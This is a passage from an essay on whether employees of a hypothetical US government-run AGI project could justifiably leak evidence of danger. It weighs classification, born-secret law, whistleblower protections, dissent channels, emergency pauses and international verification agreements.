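All this assumes that AI secrets belong to private companies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses how the American government could run such a project more safely, without taking a position on whether it should.

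Suppose the government takes over an AI company and classifies a test result the company had suppressed. This doesn't change how dangerous the company's model is, but an employee who gives the result to a reporter now risks prison as well as dismissal, and she probably couldn't tell a jury why she did it. She also can't lawfully show the result to a state attorney general or an outside evaluator unless the government has authorised them to see it.

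Classification would also bring back much of Delmas's presumption against leaking, because elected officials would be responsible for the secrecy. The presumption would be stronger if Congress had debated the project openly than if a president had taken control with little public discussion. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to do something like this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts, though how far those powers go is contested.

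If the government controlled AI development, the common defence of Snowden would also apply. The government would be building the dangerous system in its citizens' name, so they would have the same claim to know about it as they had to know about mass surveillance. Government control would therefore strengthen the case for telling the public about a danger, as well as the case for obeying the secrecy rules.

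Congress could also treat AI designs as it treats nuclear ones. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about bomb design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, or "born secret", even if that person has never worked for the government. This rule allowed the government to take *The Progressive* to court over Morland's own research. A similar law for AI could restrict university researchers and journalists as well as employees. It might stop an independent researcher from publishing evidence that a model was dangerous.

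Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to make leaks less necessary. Technical staff would have a dissent channel that had to resolve their concerns, not just record them, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a system American agencies set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

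The treatment of the Manhattan Project's scientists is a good reason to want protections like these. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later advised the government privately against developing the hydrogen bomb. He lost his security clearance in 1954 after a humiliating hearing. Theodore Hall, who had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had a distinguished career in biophysics. Gusterson concludes that the American security establishment punished dissent more severely than espionage.

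Staff might gain some legal protection by becoming public employees. Bommasani and colleagues note that American whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector than in the private sector. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests bringing the dissent channel under the federal whistleblower law. But Delmas points out that this law excludes intelligence employees, so staff on an AGI project run by the NSA could have less protection than staff on one run by the Department of Energy.

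Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if they can't show a substantial and specific danger. This would suit warnings about future AI models much better than the present standard does. But Hall, too, believed he was making a catastrophe less likely. The rule would be safe enough if it covered only reports to the project's overseers and Congress, but extending it to reports to anyone the employee thought might help would be reckless.

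If governments agreed to limit AI development, though, an employee might have a good reason to tell foreigners. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways states could check one another's compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential. One is a whistleblower programme that accepts only narrow, non-public reports. It would need no new technology, but they doubt that anyone can predict how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An American who reported a forbidden training run would, like Hall, help a rival government learn what her own was hiding. Unlike Hall, she would be revealing a violation rather than a design, and her government would have agreed in advance to let her report it.
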